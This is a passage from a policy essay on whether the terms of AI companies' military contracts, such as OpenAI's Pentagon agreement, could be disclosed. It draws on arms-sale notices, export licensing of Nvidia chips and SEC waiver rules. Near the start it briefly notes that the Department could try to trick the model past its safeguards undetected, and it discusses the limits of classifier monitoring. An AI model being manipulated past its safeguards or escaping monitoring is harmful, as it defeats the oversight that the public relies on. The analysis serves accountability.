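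OpenAI offers a different kind of assurance, based on its own classifiers and cleared staff. It claims that running the model in its own cloud "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". This checks how the model is used, which reading the contract can't do. If it works, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic could.

Monitoring probably works better for some violations than for others. A classifier could plausibly flag a request to match thousands of names to phone locations. It would have more trouble determining whether those people were American, or whether the military had set out to track them or come across them incidentally, and the contract's limit depends on those facts. The commenter also warned that, unless the contract forbids it, the Department could lawfully try to trick the model past its safeguards, and that OpenAI wouldn't find out if it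 kept no record of the exchanges. OpenAI can verify compliance independently of the Department, but it is a party to the deal. An outside body would need to see the same records before its assurance was much more reliable than the company's.

### Can the public trust an assurance?

Overseers can grow too close to the organisations they check. SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself.

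METR's published criticisms are a decent reply to the charge that it is too friendly, but they don't address SE Gyges's other complaint, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Only a law could give an AI auditor the same protection.

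Critics also doubt that anyone has the necessary expertise. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Both papers are about the risks of the models, but a contract is much easier to audit. A competent lawyer can tell whether it limits surveillance and whether the company's blog post describes that limit fairly. The shortage of expertise becomes serious again when the overseer has to judge whether a filter enforces the limit.

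If a company or agency refuses access, an overseer without legal powers can do little except announce the refusal. The announcement is still useful, because readers who know that an auditor asked for the government contracts and didn't get them will trust a clean report less. But the overseer needs a right to disclose refusals, agreed before the work starts, as METR had for redactions.

The hardest objection to answer is that relying on an overseer's assurance only means trusting the overseer instead of the company. People accept a company's audited accounts without seeing every invoice, but financial auditors apply published standards, and no agreed standard exists for an acceptable exception. An overseer who approved of one would partly be giving a political opinion about what the military should do. Assurances are therefore more useful on factual questions, such as whether the contract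 matches the company's public description or whether two suppliers have the same limits.

The overseer's instructions can also be public even if the contract is confidential. In September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews advanced AI systems, and objected to a confidential process. It would be reasonable to demand the same of anyone who reviews exceptions. A company could publish the auditor's name, the questions the auditor asked and the kinds of document the auditor was allowed to read without revealing any of the contract.

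## Can terms be published without harming security? Evidence from arms sales

When the United States plans a large arms sale abroad, the government routinely names the buyer and describes the weapons in public, and usually gives the number and the price. It can put sensitive details in a classified annex for Congress. Arms sales are therefore a good test of whether a government can describe a sensitive deal in public without helping an enemy.

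### How a sale reaches the public

The rules are in section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act, which covers two kinds of sale. In a government-to-government sale, the US government sells the weapons to a foreign government itself. In a commercial sale, an American company sells them directly under a State Department licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), written by Congress's own research staff, describes the steps for a government-to-government sale:

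1. The State Department informally tells the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees, usually 20 to 40 days before formal notice. A member who objects can place a hold. The Department generally doesn't proceed during a hold, but no law stops it.
2. If the sale is large enough, the President formally notifies Congress.
3. The government waits 30 days before issuing its offer to the buyer, or 15 days if the buyer is a close ally.
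4. Congress can prohibit the sale during the wait by passing a joint resolution, which the President can veto. It can also block or change the sale by ordinary legislation at any time before delivery.

The current thresholds for formal notice depend on what the government is selling and to whom.

| Type of sale | Most countries (30 days) | NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand (15 days) |
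|---|---|---|
| Major defense equipment | $14 million | $25 million |
| Other defense articles or services | $50 million | $100 million |
| Design and construction (government-to-government only) | $200 million | $300 million |
| Firearms (commercial only) | $1 million | $1 million |

Congress set the $14 million and $50 million figures in 1981, so inflation has brought many smaller deals within the rules. A bill would raise the $50 million threshold to $83 million (Congress.wiki, 2025).

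Since 1996, Congress has also required the President to publish the full unclassified text of each notice of a government-to-government sale in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Officials have usually posted a shorter announcement much sooner. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Major Arms Sales* (2025), for example, announced a possible $500 million sale of rocket launchers to Bahrain on the day the agency notified Congress. Since February 2026, these announcements have appeared on the State Department's website.

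The number of notices per year is harder to determine. The government numbers each notice, and the Department of Defense's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026) corrects one numbered 24-111. That suggests roughly a hundred or more in the 2024 series, though officials may skip numbers or assign them to sales that stall.

### What a notice contains

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026) describes a sale to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The government told Congress about the sale on 1 May and published the notice in the Federal Register a month later. The notice lists 1,500 guidance units that turn unguided rockets into laser-guided ones, along with launchers, warheads and fuzes. It also gives the estimated price, $147.6 million, and names the main contractor, BAE Systems, and the US service responsible, the Navy.

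An annex explains that the rockets steer towards laser light reflected from the target, and that an aircraft or troops on the ground can aim the laser. It lists the highest classification of anything in the sale as "SECRET" and warns that an advanced adversary who learned "the specific hardware and software elements" could develop countermeasures. The public can therefore read what the weapon does and why its details are sensitive without learning those details.

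The law is fairly strict about what the government can leave out. Under the U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports*, officials may classify the price, quantity and descriptive details only if publishing them would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States", and they must then describe the damage they expect. They may also classify the entry on sensitive technology if necessary. The law gives them no similar option for the buyer's name.

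The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee regularly has the notices printed in the Congressional Record, including in May (Congressional Record, 2026). When a notice has a classified annex, senators can read the annex at the committee's office, but the public cannot.

However, the notices leave out the contract and contain very little about how the buyer will use the weapons. Both matter a great deal for negotiated exceptions. The UAE notice gives only general assurances, such as that the sale will improve the country's ability to meet "current and future threats". A committee can request a longer statement covering 16 subjects, including the buyer's intended use, but the duty to publish doesn't cover it.

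An arms notice covers three of the five levels of disclosure: that a deal exists, who the customer is and what kind of goods it covers. It doesn't include the contract's text or show how the goods are used. The arms system is therefore good evidence that a government can name a customer and describe a deal, but weak evidence that it can publish the contract.

### Commercial sales get less publicity

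For commercial sales, the State Department publishes a short letter and withholds the fuller certification sent to Congress. According to the letters in the Federal Register (2026), the certification is unclassified but contains business information that could cause "competitive harm" to the American company. The letters omit the company's name and give the sale's value only as a threshold, such as "$100,000,000 or more".

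The letters can still be specific about the weapons. One describes .50 calibre machine guns with spare barrels for Ukraine, a country at war, and another describes the export to the United Kingdom of parts for an air-to-air missile. The State Department evidently decided it could publish these facts safely, even though it withheld the price and the seller.

The letters also appear late. On 17 February 2026 the Department published 49 letters, the earliest dated 2 July 2025. The State Department's *Notifications to the Congress of Proposed Commercial Export Licenses* (2026) added ten more in May, the earliest from November. The law requires "timely" publication, but when a letter is delayed six or seven months, congressional review ends long before the public can read it.

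Most of the money goes through this less open channel. Commercial sales accounted for $226.8 billion of the $331.2 billion total, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025*. Congress also ended notices for certain exports that no longer need a licence, through a 2025 amendment in the U.S. Code.

A disclosure rule for AI could easily have the same result. If it let companies cite business confidentiality to withhold anything beyond a short summary, they would probably publish something like these letters. Readers would learn, perhaps half a year late, that an agency had an exception for intelligence analysis, but nothing about its limits.

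### Congress can object but rarely wins

Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval, although the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* counts 274 such resolutions since 1974. The President can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Objections have sometimes changed a sale anyway:

- In 1981 President Reagan made written commitments to Congress about radar aircraft for Saudi Arabia, and the Senate then narrowly let the sale proceed. Congress later required him to certify that the commitments had been met before delivery.
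- In 1986 both chambers voted to block missiles for Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.
- In 2016 members of Congress objected to using US aid to help Pakistan buy F-16 fighters. The State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired.

The President can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. The Congressional Research Service lists the waivers from 2019 to March 2026, and Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, summarises those from May. The table adds the waivers' values where officials or reporters have given them.

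| Date of waiver | Buyer | Weapons or services | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, UAE and Jordan | 22 transfers, including guided bomb parts | $8.1 billion |
| 24 April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition | $165 million |
| 8 and 29 December 2023 | Israel | Tank and artillery rounds | $254 million together |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Air defence support and rocket launchers | $168 million together |
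| 28 February 2025 | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers | Nearly $3 billion |
| 6 March 2026 | Israel | Several types of bomb | Not given |
| 19 March 2026 | UAE, Kuwait and Jordan | Radars, missiles and aircraft support | Kuwait's share probably $8.0 billion |
| May 2026 | Israel, UAE, Kuwait and Qatar | Guided rockets and air defence | UAE's rockets $147.6 million |

The figure for Kuwait comes from a notice by the Department of Defense (2026) that probably covers the radar sale.

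Informal congressional holds are no more reliable. In September 2026, the State Department told the committees about a planned $2.8 billion sale to Israel that included 40,000 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each. The next day Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, refused to clear it because of concerns about civilians in Gaza and Lebanon. *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (Lee, 2026) reported that his objection probably wouldn't affect the sale because the Secretary of State could declare an emergency. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that holds are one of Congress's few practical tools and that the administration's disregard of the informal process is a serious blow.

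Declaring an emergency lets the government send the weapons sooner, but it still has to tell the public about the sale. For AI, this is an argument for making disclosure independent of any power to block a deal. Officials who want to move fast could then skip the waiting period without keeping the terms secret.

However, the notice for the UAE's guided rockets doesn't mention an emergency, even though the sale appears to be one of the May emergency sales. Officials may have put their justification in a separate document, but someone reading only the notice would think the sale had gone through ordinary review.

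### Britain, the European Union and the Arms Trade Treaty

Other governments also publish information about arms exports, mostly as statistics after they have made a decision. The British government releases licensing data every quarter. The data include the destination, a description of the goods, the value of standard licences and the number of refusals, but generally not the names of the exporter or the final user.

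Britain also grants open licences, which let a company make any number of shipments of specified goods to specified places. The statistics list these licences without a value, because nobody knows in advance how much the company will ship. An any-lawful-use clause in an AI contract has the same problem, because readers of the published clause couldn't tell how much surveillance or targeting the customer will do.

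The European Union publishes an annual report and a database of its member states' arms exports, with licence values by destination and type of equipment, although some governments supply incomplete figures for actual deliveries. Members also tell one another which licences they refuse, so that a buyer can't simply take the same order to a neighbour, but they keep the details of those refusals confidential. Publishing totals and sharing individual cases privately is a reasonable compromise, and regulators could do something similar with requests for AI exceptions that companies turn down.

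The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, requires its members to report their imports and exports of major weapons every year. Members can omit information that is commercially sensitive or affects national security, and they can choose to share the whole report only with other members. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

Members have become much less open under this system. About 2% of the reports covering 2015 were confidential, compared with roughly a third of those covering the early 2020s. Many members don't report at all. The confidential option may still have some value, because some governments might not file reports if they had to publish them. But governments can choose secrecy without showing that publication would cause harm, whereas the American law requires officials to describe the damage. An AI disclosure rule should follow the American approach,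 because companies and agencies would have strong incentives to use an easy exemption.

### Has publication caused harm?

No study appears to have measured whether arms notices damage security. Such a study would be difficult because an enemy that used a notice to prepare for a new weapon would be unlikely to admit it. Researchers would also have trouble separating the notice's effect from the effects of satellite images, press reports and the buyer's own announcements.

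Some indirect evidence suggests that the harm is small. Administrations of both parties have published detailed notices for three decades, including for sales to countries at war. If the notices regularly revealed important secrets, officials would presumably have classified more of them or asked Congress to end the practice. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the notices omit the most sensitive details, so it supports publishing a carefully written summary of a deal but not all of its terms.

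The clearest documented harms from disclosure are diplomatic. In January 2010 the United States notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan worth about $6.4 billion, and China suspended military exchanges the next day. China objected to the weapons themselves and would have discovered them eventually, but the announcement gave it an occasion to retaliate. A State Department official told Congress in 2017 that the informal review is confidential so that lawmakers can raise concerns without damaging relations with the buyer. Protecting diplomatic relations is a legitimate reason for confidentiality, but it is different from preventing an enemy from using published terms to harm soldiers.

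Publication has also helped people challenge decisions. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British group, sued the government over licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully because they hadn't assessed whether the Saudi-led coalition had already broken the laws of war. The government stopped granting new licences of this kind while it reconsidered. It resumed in 2020, and a second lawsuit failed in 2023.

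The licensing statistics showed campaigners how large the trade was, but the statistics weren't enough to win the case, which was about how ministers had made their decisions. The judges also considered secret evidence in closed hearings. Similarly, people could learn from a published AI exception that there is something worth challenging, but they would need a court or an overseer to examine the unpublished details.

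The American examples from the 1980s are better evidence for telling Congress early, in a form its members can discuss openly, than for publishing notices. Reagan changed his plans after fierce public debate, but Congress didn't require notices to be published in the Federal Register until 1996.

### Where the comparison fails

An arms notice describes goods going to a foreign state, whereas a negotiated exception describes what a customer, often part of the publisher's own government, may do. A buyer may want its enemies to know about the missiles listed in a notice, since they serve partly as a deterrent. An agency gains no such benefit from revealing that it may use a model to analyse intercepted messages.

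The government would also have more reason to be vague about its own use of AI than about arms sales. When it announces a sale to the UAE, most of the awkward questions are about what another country might do. If the Department of Defense described its permission to use AI on Americans' data, the questions would be about the Department itself, and the public would have more reason to want the details.

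A part of section 36 that is closer to the AI case requires the President to send Congress a quarterly report listing larger transfers of munitions from the Department of Defense to other US agencies. The U.S. Code requires the report to name the recipient and include "a discussion of what that entity will do with those munitions items". Congress has therefore already accepted that one part of the government can describe how another will use dangerous equipment.

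However, this rule exempts munitions used solely within the United States and those used for intelligence activities that have their own reporting rules. An AI rule with the same exemptions would miss domestic surveillance and foreign intelligence analysis, which are two of the main reasons people want to see the exceptions. The quarterly report is also not covered by the duty to publish in the Federal Register.

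Dollar thresholds would also work badly for AI. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. An exception in one of those deals could matter far more than one in a $200 million contract for translating maintenance manuals. A sensible rule would apply, regardless of price, when a contract loosens safeguards or permits a use that the company's policy forbids.

### A draft notice for OpenAI's agreement

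OpenAI has published enough of its February 2026 agreement with the Department to fill in most of a notice like those for arms sales. The table below adapts the format of the UAE notice and adds rows for limits, safeguards and staff, which matter more for an AI model than for a rocket. Entries come from OpenAI unless otherwise noted.

| Field | Draft entry | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | US Department of Defense. Its intelligence agencies would need a new agreement. | Public |
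| Value | Not published for this agreement. OpenAI's 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million. | Total public; detailed prices delayed |
| Service and permitted use | OpenAI models for classified work, available only through the cloud, for all lawful purposes | Public |
| Limits on surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased data | Public |
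| Limits on weapons and policing | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. No domestic law enforcement beyond what the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws allow. | Public |
| Safeguards | OpenAI controls its own filters and doesn't supply models without safety training. | Who controls them public; what they block classified |
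| Company staff | Cleared engineers help the government, with safety researchers also involved. | Roles public; numbers delayed; locations classified |
| Responsible office | Not published | Public |
| Earlier agreements | The 2025 contract | Public |
| Sales commissions | Not published | Public |
| Sensitivity annex | Details of particular missions, data sources and technical methods | Classified, with a written account of the expected damage |
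| Date | Agreed 27 February 2026; further wording published 2 March | Public |

Most of the entries marked public are already on OpenAI's website, so printing them in a notice would give an adversary little new information. The notice would still be useful because the Department would have to confirm the entries. Readers currently have to rely on OpenAI's statements that it controls the safeguards and that intelligence agencies need a new agreement. If the Department signed a notice containing both statements, either party would find it harder to claim later that they had agreed to something else.

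Some of the suggested treatments are debatable. Arms notices usually include a total price. Publishing one for OpenAI might help its competitors, but wouldn't reveal how OpenAI calculated it. The number of engineers is also less sensitive than it might seem, since the UAE notice publicly states that the sale won't require extra American staff in the country. But a sudden increase in engineers at one command could reveal an operation, so it makes sense to publish the number later and keep the locations secret.

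Unlike an arms sale notice, this notice would also need to include the exact wording of the limits. Critics who read the text of OpenAI's surveillance clause found gaps that a summary would have hidden. Publishing the limits in full and summarising the rest would allow the same scrutiny without exposing technical details.

The timing of disclosure also matters. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites an Axios report that the parties still hadn't formally signed the revised agreement on the morning of 3 March. Critics were reading the new wording while the parties could still change it. Even the 15-day wait for arms sales to close allies would have given critics much longer, and the Department could have declared an emergency if it needed the models immediately.

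The arms rules also require notice of some later changes. If the government upgrades a weapon before delivery and within ten years of the original notice, it must send Congress a new report at least 45 days before delivering it. A notice from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2026) reports an upgrade to a UAE sale first notified in 2019. AI companies update their models too often to require a notice for every new version, but a change to the permitted uses or the safeguards should require one. For example, if OpenAI agreed to supply the National Security Agency, the Department would have to publish a new notice, and readers would know that the February terms were no longer complete.

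## Is reporting to overseers enough? Evidence from export licences

Dual-use goods, such as machine tools and advanced chips, have both civilian and military uses. American controls on exporting them are a better test than arms sales of whether it is enough to inform only overseers. The government publishes the rules but keeps each licence confidential, showing licences to certain committees of Congress on request. People who want overseers to check AI exceptions in private are proposing a similar arrangement. The comparison favours their proposal, because these committees have a legal right to see the documents, which an AI company's outside auditor lacks.

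### Public rules and private licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, runs the export licensing system. Its published regulations describe the controlled goods and the destinations that require a licence. They also include exceptions that let anyone who meets the conditions export without applying for a licence. For example, an engineer can usually take a controlled laptop abroad for work if they bring it back within a year.

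Under its validated end-user programme, the Bureau also vets foreign companies and publishes the names of those it approves, along with the goods each may receive without individual licences. This is more open than Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which doesn't name its participants.

If no exception applies, the exporter needs an individual licence, which resembles a negotiated exception. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to withhold "the license application, license, or other authorization itself" unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The secrecy law for Other Transaction agreements is narrower because it doesn't cover the signed agreement.

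Regulators can also move a permission from a public list to a confidential licence. In 2025 the Bureau announced that it was removing Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories from the validated end-user list. According to press reports, both companies then received annual licences to keep importing American chipmaking tools. The terms of these licences are confidential, whereas anyone could read the old permissions. An AI company could similarly make its permissions private by closing a verified-access programme and signing separate contracts with its members.

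The Bureau can refuse a sale that both the seller and the buyer want, whereas a negotiated exception needs only the agreement of the AI company and its customer. This difference matters throughout the comparison.

### Who can see a licence

The Bureau refers applications to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can object and take a disagreement to more senior officials. The table shows who else can see the records and what they may do with them.

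| Reader | What they can see | What they may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Applications, supporting documents and licences | Licence details only if the Secretary finds release to be in the national interest |
| Reviewing departments | Applications the Bureau refers to them | Licence details stay confidential |
| Committees of Congress with jurisdiction | Anything the Bureau has obtained, if the chair or senior minority member asks | Confidential material only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest |
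| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Records it requests, within the limits of its own statute | Confidential material only to Congress |
| Public | Regulations, licence exceptions, lists of restricted buyers and aggregate statistics | Anything |

The statistics show roughly how many applications the Bureau approves or denies for a country. A reader could learn from them that approvals for China had risen, but not which companies were buying.

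The senior minority member's right to ask for records is unusually strong because it doesn't depend on which party is in control. Elizabeth Warren could not use it when she asked Hegseth for the military's AI contracts in July 2026, so she had to rely on his cooperation. Later that month she wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, about a possible loophole in the rules for chip factories. This time she invoked the Act, which required him to produce the records, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

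But the Act sets no deadline for an answer. Even if Kessler handed over confidential records, Warren couldn't publish them without the support of the full committee, where her party was in the minority. An overseer with excellent access may therefore be able to tell the public very little.

### The 2025 reporting law

A committee can request a licence only if it has a reason to look for one. Congress tried to address this with the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which President Trump signed on 19 August 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025) attributes the law to concern in Congress about the Bureau's openness, particularly over sales to restricted companies in China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. The House passed the bill by voice vote and the Senate passed it unanimously,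 according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025).

The Bureau must now report every year to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. Ronny Jackson, a Republican sponsor, said the reports would cover each application, "clarifying the applicant, the recipient, and the decision made", according to WorldECR's *US law grants Congressional oversight of export licence applications* (2025). The reports also cover end-use checks, in which officials investigate whether a buyer is using the goods as promised. Congress will now receive this information without asking, though it could already have requested all of it, as Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out.

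That is an improvement, but the law applies only to certain buyers. According to DLA Piper's *President Trump signs the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency* (2025), a buyer must be both in an embargoed country and on one of two Commerce Department lists, the Entity List or the Military End-User List. Some large Chinese technology firms appear only on the Department of Defense's separate list of Chinese military companies, so the annual report does not cover them.

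A year had passed by August 2026, but no report under the law is known to have become public. The licence details in any report would remain confidential anyway. A yearly report can also arrive long after the goods have shipped. For AI exceptions, a rule that depended on a list of sensitive customers would have the same weakness. Requiring a report whenever a company grants an exception would be safer.

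### The price of permission to sell to China

Nvidia's sales to China tested the system on a subject Congress cared about a great deal. The company had designed its H20 chip to stay within the published limits for China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia privately that the H20 now needed a licence. The public found out from Nvidia, which reported the change to investors because it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments.

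The government relented that summer. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China, and Trump confirmed it. In its next quarterly filing, Nvidia reported that it had licences for some Chinese customers, whom it didn't name, but hadn't yet shipped them any H20s. It also said the government had not published a regulation requiring the 15% payment.

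In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. The mechanism was complicated. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the congressional tax committees, described it in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026):

1. Nvidia sends the chips from Taiwan, where its supplier makes them, to the United States for a security review.
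2. The government charges a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country, using a law meant for imports that threaten national security.
3. The Commerce Department grants export licences.
4. Nvidia sends the chips on to China.

Wyden and Neal call this an unconstitutional tax on exports, and the Constitution does forbid such taxes. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in approving licences, much as an AI company has one in granting exceptions to a paying customer. That is a good reason for someone else to check the decisions.

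The letter also shows how little these two members could confirm. They wrote it on 12 November 2026, nearly a year after Trump's announcement, and relied heavily on newspaper reports. They referred to a report on semiconductor imports that the Commerce Secretary had "allegedly transmitted" to Trump the previous December. They asked the Department to preserve its records so they could investigate later.

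Part of the trouble may be that the deal combined a tariff with an export licence. Wyden and Neal's committees handle tariffs, while other committees oversee licences. Oversight of an AI exception could be split in the same way, with one committee responsible for the military contract and another for the surveillance it permits.

### What the House committee published

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish records of Nvidia's and AMD's export licence applications. Its press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), called this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau had approved 879,868 of them.

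Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The committee said all four are on the Department of Defense's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. It also said every application listed the risk of the chips being diverted as "low". Mast, the Republican chairman, called two firms named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, fake companies.

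The records are much more informative than statistics, but they were easy to misread. The four buyers account for about 31% of the chips approved. The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May, and some of the buyers were added to the military list only after the Bureau had cleared their licences. Chris McGuire, a former US official, treated the chips as delivered when he said it was "astonishing" that military-linked companies had received over 30% of the chips sent to China.

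The same figures support a more favourable reading. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, noted that the Bureau had approved only about one chip in four, so it evidently wasn't approving everything. Nvidia said the review had taken more than six months and the approvals came with strict conditions. Outsiders could at least use the figures to argue about the Bureau's judgment, which they couldn't do while the records were confidential.

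The licence records didn't show how many chips had reached China. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler had told the committee in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from chip sales in China. Inquisitr attributes that money to the H200 and related chips, while *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to less advanced ones. The licence records can't show which is right because they stop in May.

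### How well the overseers did

The table shows how the main facts about the two chips became public.

| Date | What became public | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The H20 now needed a licence | Nvidia's report to investors |
| August 2025 | The government wanted 15% of H20 revenue from China | Press report, confirmed by Trump and then by Nvidia's filing |
| December 2025 | Nvidia could sell the H200 in return for 25% | Trump's announcement |
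| July 2026 | Few H200s had reached China | Kessler's testimony to Congress |
| 7 November 2026 | Two approved buyers had empty offices | The New York Times |
| 19 November 2026 | Names of buyers and numbers of chips | Vote of the House committee |

Congress's disclosure was the most detailed but also the last. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), the Bureau's summary covered 21 applications and was dated 11 May, six months before the committee released it. It isn't clear when the committee received the summary. If members had it by the summer, they kept usable information confidential for months. If they received it only in November, the Bureau was slow to provide it. Either delay would be a reason to doubt that overseers will catch a bad decision quickly.

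The applications contained enough information to act on. A suspicious reader could have looked for the office of a buyer named in one, which is roughly what journalists did. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, describes New Matrix as a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company. The Bureau had cleared it to assemble servers containing H200s. The public learned this from a newspaper, though overseers may have noticed it privately.

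Press reports also prompted much of the other activity in Congress that month. On 11 November, senators asked three senior officials for a briefing after "new reporting" about a suspected Chinese intelligence operation aimed at Nvidia's chief executive (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). A week later a Republican chairman requested briefings for similar reasons, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. These letters covered much more than licensing, so they don't prove that the licence reports failed, but they suggest that members often learn from leaks what to ask.

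Some problems would be hard to find even in complete licence files. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. An approved application wouldn't normally record such pressure. An overseer of AI exceptions would similarly need to interview staff as well as read the contract, which wouldn't show whether a company's safety team had objected.

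The committee eventually used its power to publish, against an administration of the chairman's own party. It had also published data in 2021 on licences for suppliers to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. Confidential access therefore has a real effect when overseers can decide to publish what they see. If only an auditor who could never release the files had read them, the public would have had to depend on newspapers.

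### Why exporters and officials want secrecy

Exporters have stronger commercial reasons for secrecy than most parties to an AI exception. A licence application identifies the customer, the product and the quantity, and often the value. If the Bureau published every application for AI chips as it arrived, Huawei, which makes competing chips, could see which Chinese companies were looking to buy and approach them while Nvidia was still waiting for a decision.

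Exporters also worry about their reputations. Jones Day's *New Legislation Expected to Increase Congressional Oversight of U.S. Export Controls* (2025) warned clients that even the annual reports to Congress might shine "a spotlight on transactions involving controversial counterparties". On the day of the November release, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3% and AMD's 7.7%, though the Nasdaq index also fell 2.2%. Investors may have been reacting to the records, to planned congressional hearings or to something else. Losing money because people object to a sale is also a weaker reason for confidentiality than losing a trade secret.

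The government defends confidentiality partly as a way to protect the quality of its decisions. Before the 2021 release, the Commerce Department warned that publishing a snapshot of licensing data could politicise the process and misrepresent the national security judgments behind it. McGuire's claim about chips "sent to China" is a fair example of such misrepresentation. Publishing a refusal could also reveal what American intelligence suspects about a buyer, and an exporter might be less frank about a doubtful customer if it expected the application to become public.

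These are good reasons not to publish applications while the Bureau is considering them. They are weaker once it has decided, and weaker still after the goods have shipped, because the buyer and seller both know about the sale and a competitor can no longer win the order. The Bureau could publish the buyer's name, the type of product and the decision after a delay, while keeping technical details and intelligence confidential. Publishing the terms of an AI exception would usually help competitors even less.

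### Reviewing chip sales like arms sales

Members of Congress have responded by proposing to review advanced chip sales much as they review arms sales. The main proposal is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast championed in the House and Senator Jim Banks in the Senate. Banks had it added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

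According to Faisal, the version under discussion in December would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation newer than the H200. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. A separate measure, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track the location or inventory of chips they ship abroad, which would help answer the question the licence records left open.

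Opponents think chip controls don't belong in the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, urged Congress to leave them out and avoid harming the industry. Nvidia had helped defeat a related measure the year before. But on 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the new measures. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, though Congress had not yet passed the bill.

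A waiting period would fix the worst timing problem, because members of Congress would hear about a sale while they could still stop it. If the rule had applied to New Matrix, they would have had 30 days to look into the company before the Bureau's approval took effect. They would still need the staff and the will to investigate, and if blocking a licence requires a joint resolution, as it does for arms sales, the President could veto that resolution.

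The public would not necessarily learn anything from the review. Unlike the law on arms sales, the Export Control Reform Act makes confidentiality the default. Unless Congress also changes that default for chips, outsiders will still have to wait for a committee to vote or for someone to talk to a reporter.

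## Does a duty to disclose exceptions work? Evidence from financial regulation

American financial regulation is a closer match for negotiated exceptions than arms sales or export licences, which both involve a government giving permission. One of its rules covers companies that write and publish their own standards, then let particular people depart from them. Researchers have counted how often companies comply with that rule. The results are mostly discouraging, but they show fairly clearly which kinds of disclosure rule are easy to avoid.

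The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has run four schemes that deal with exceptions to a published standard.

| Scheme | Published standard | Who grants the exception | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-of-ethics waivers | The company's own ethics code | The company | The public learns the officer's name, the date and the nature of the waiver within days |
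| Exemptive orders | The law on investment funds | The SEC | The public can read the application and its conditions before the SEC decides |
| Material contracts | The duty to file important contracts | The company; until 2019, the SEC | The public can read the contract, with gaps marked |
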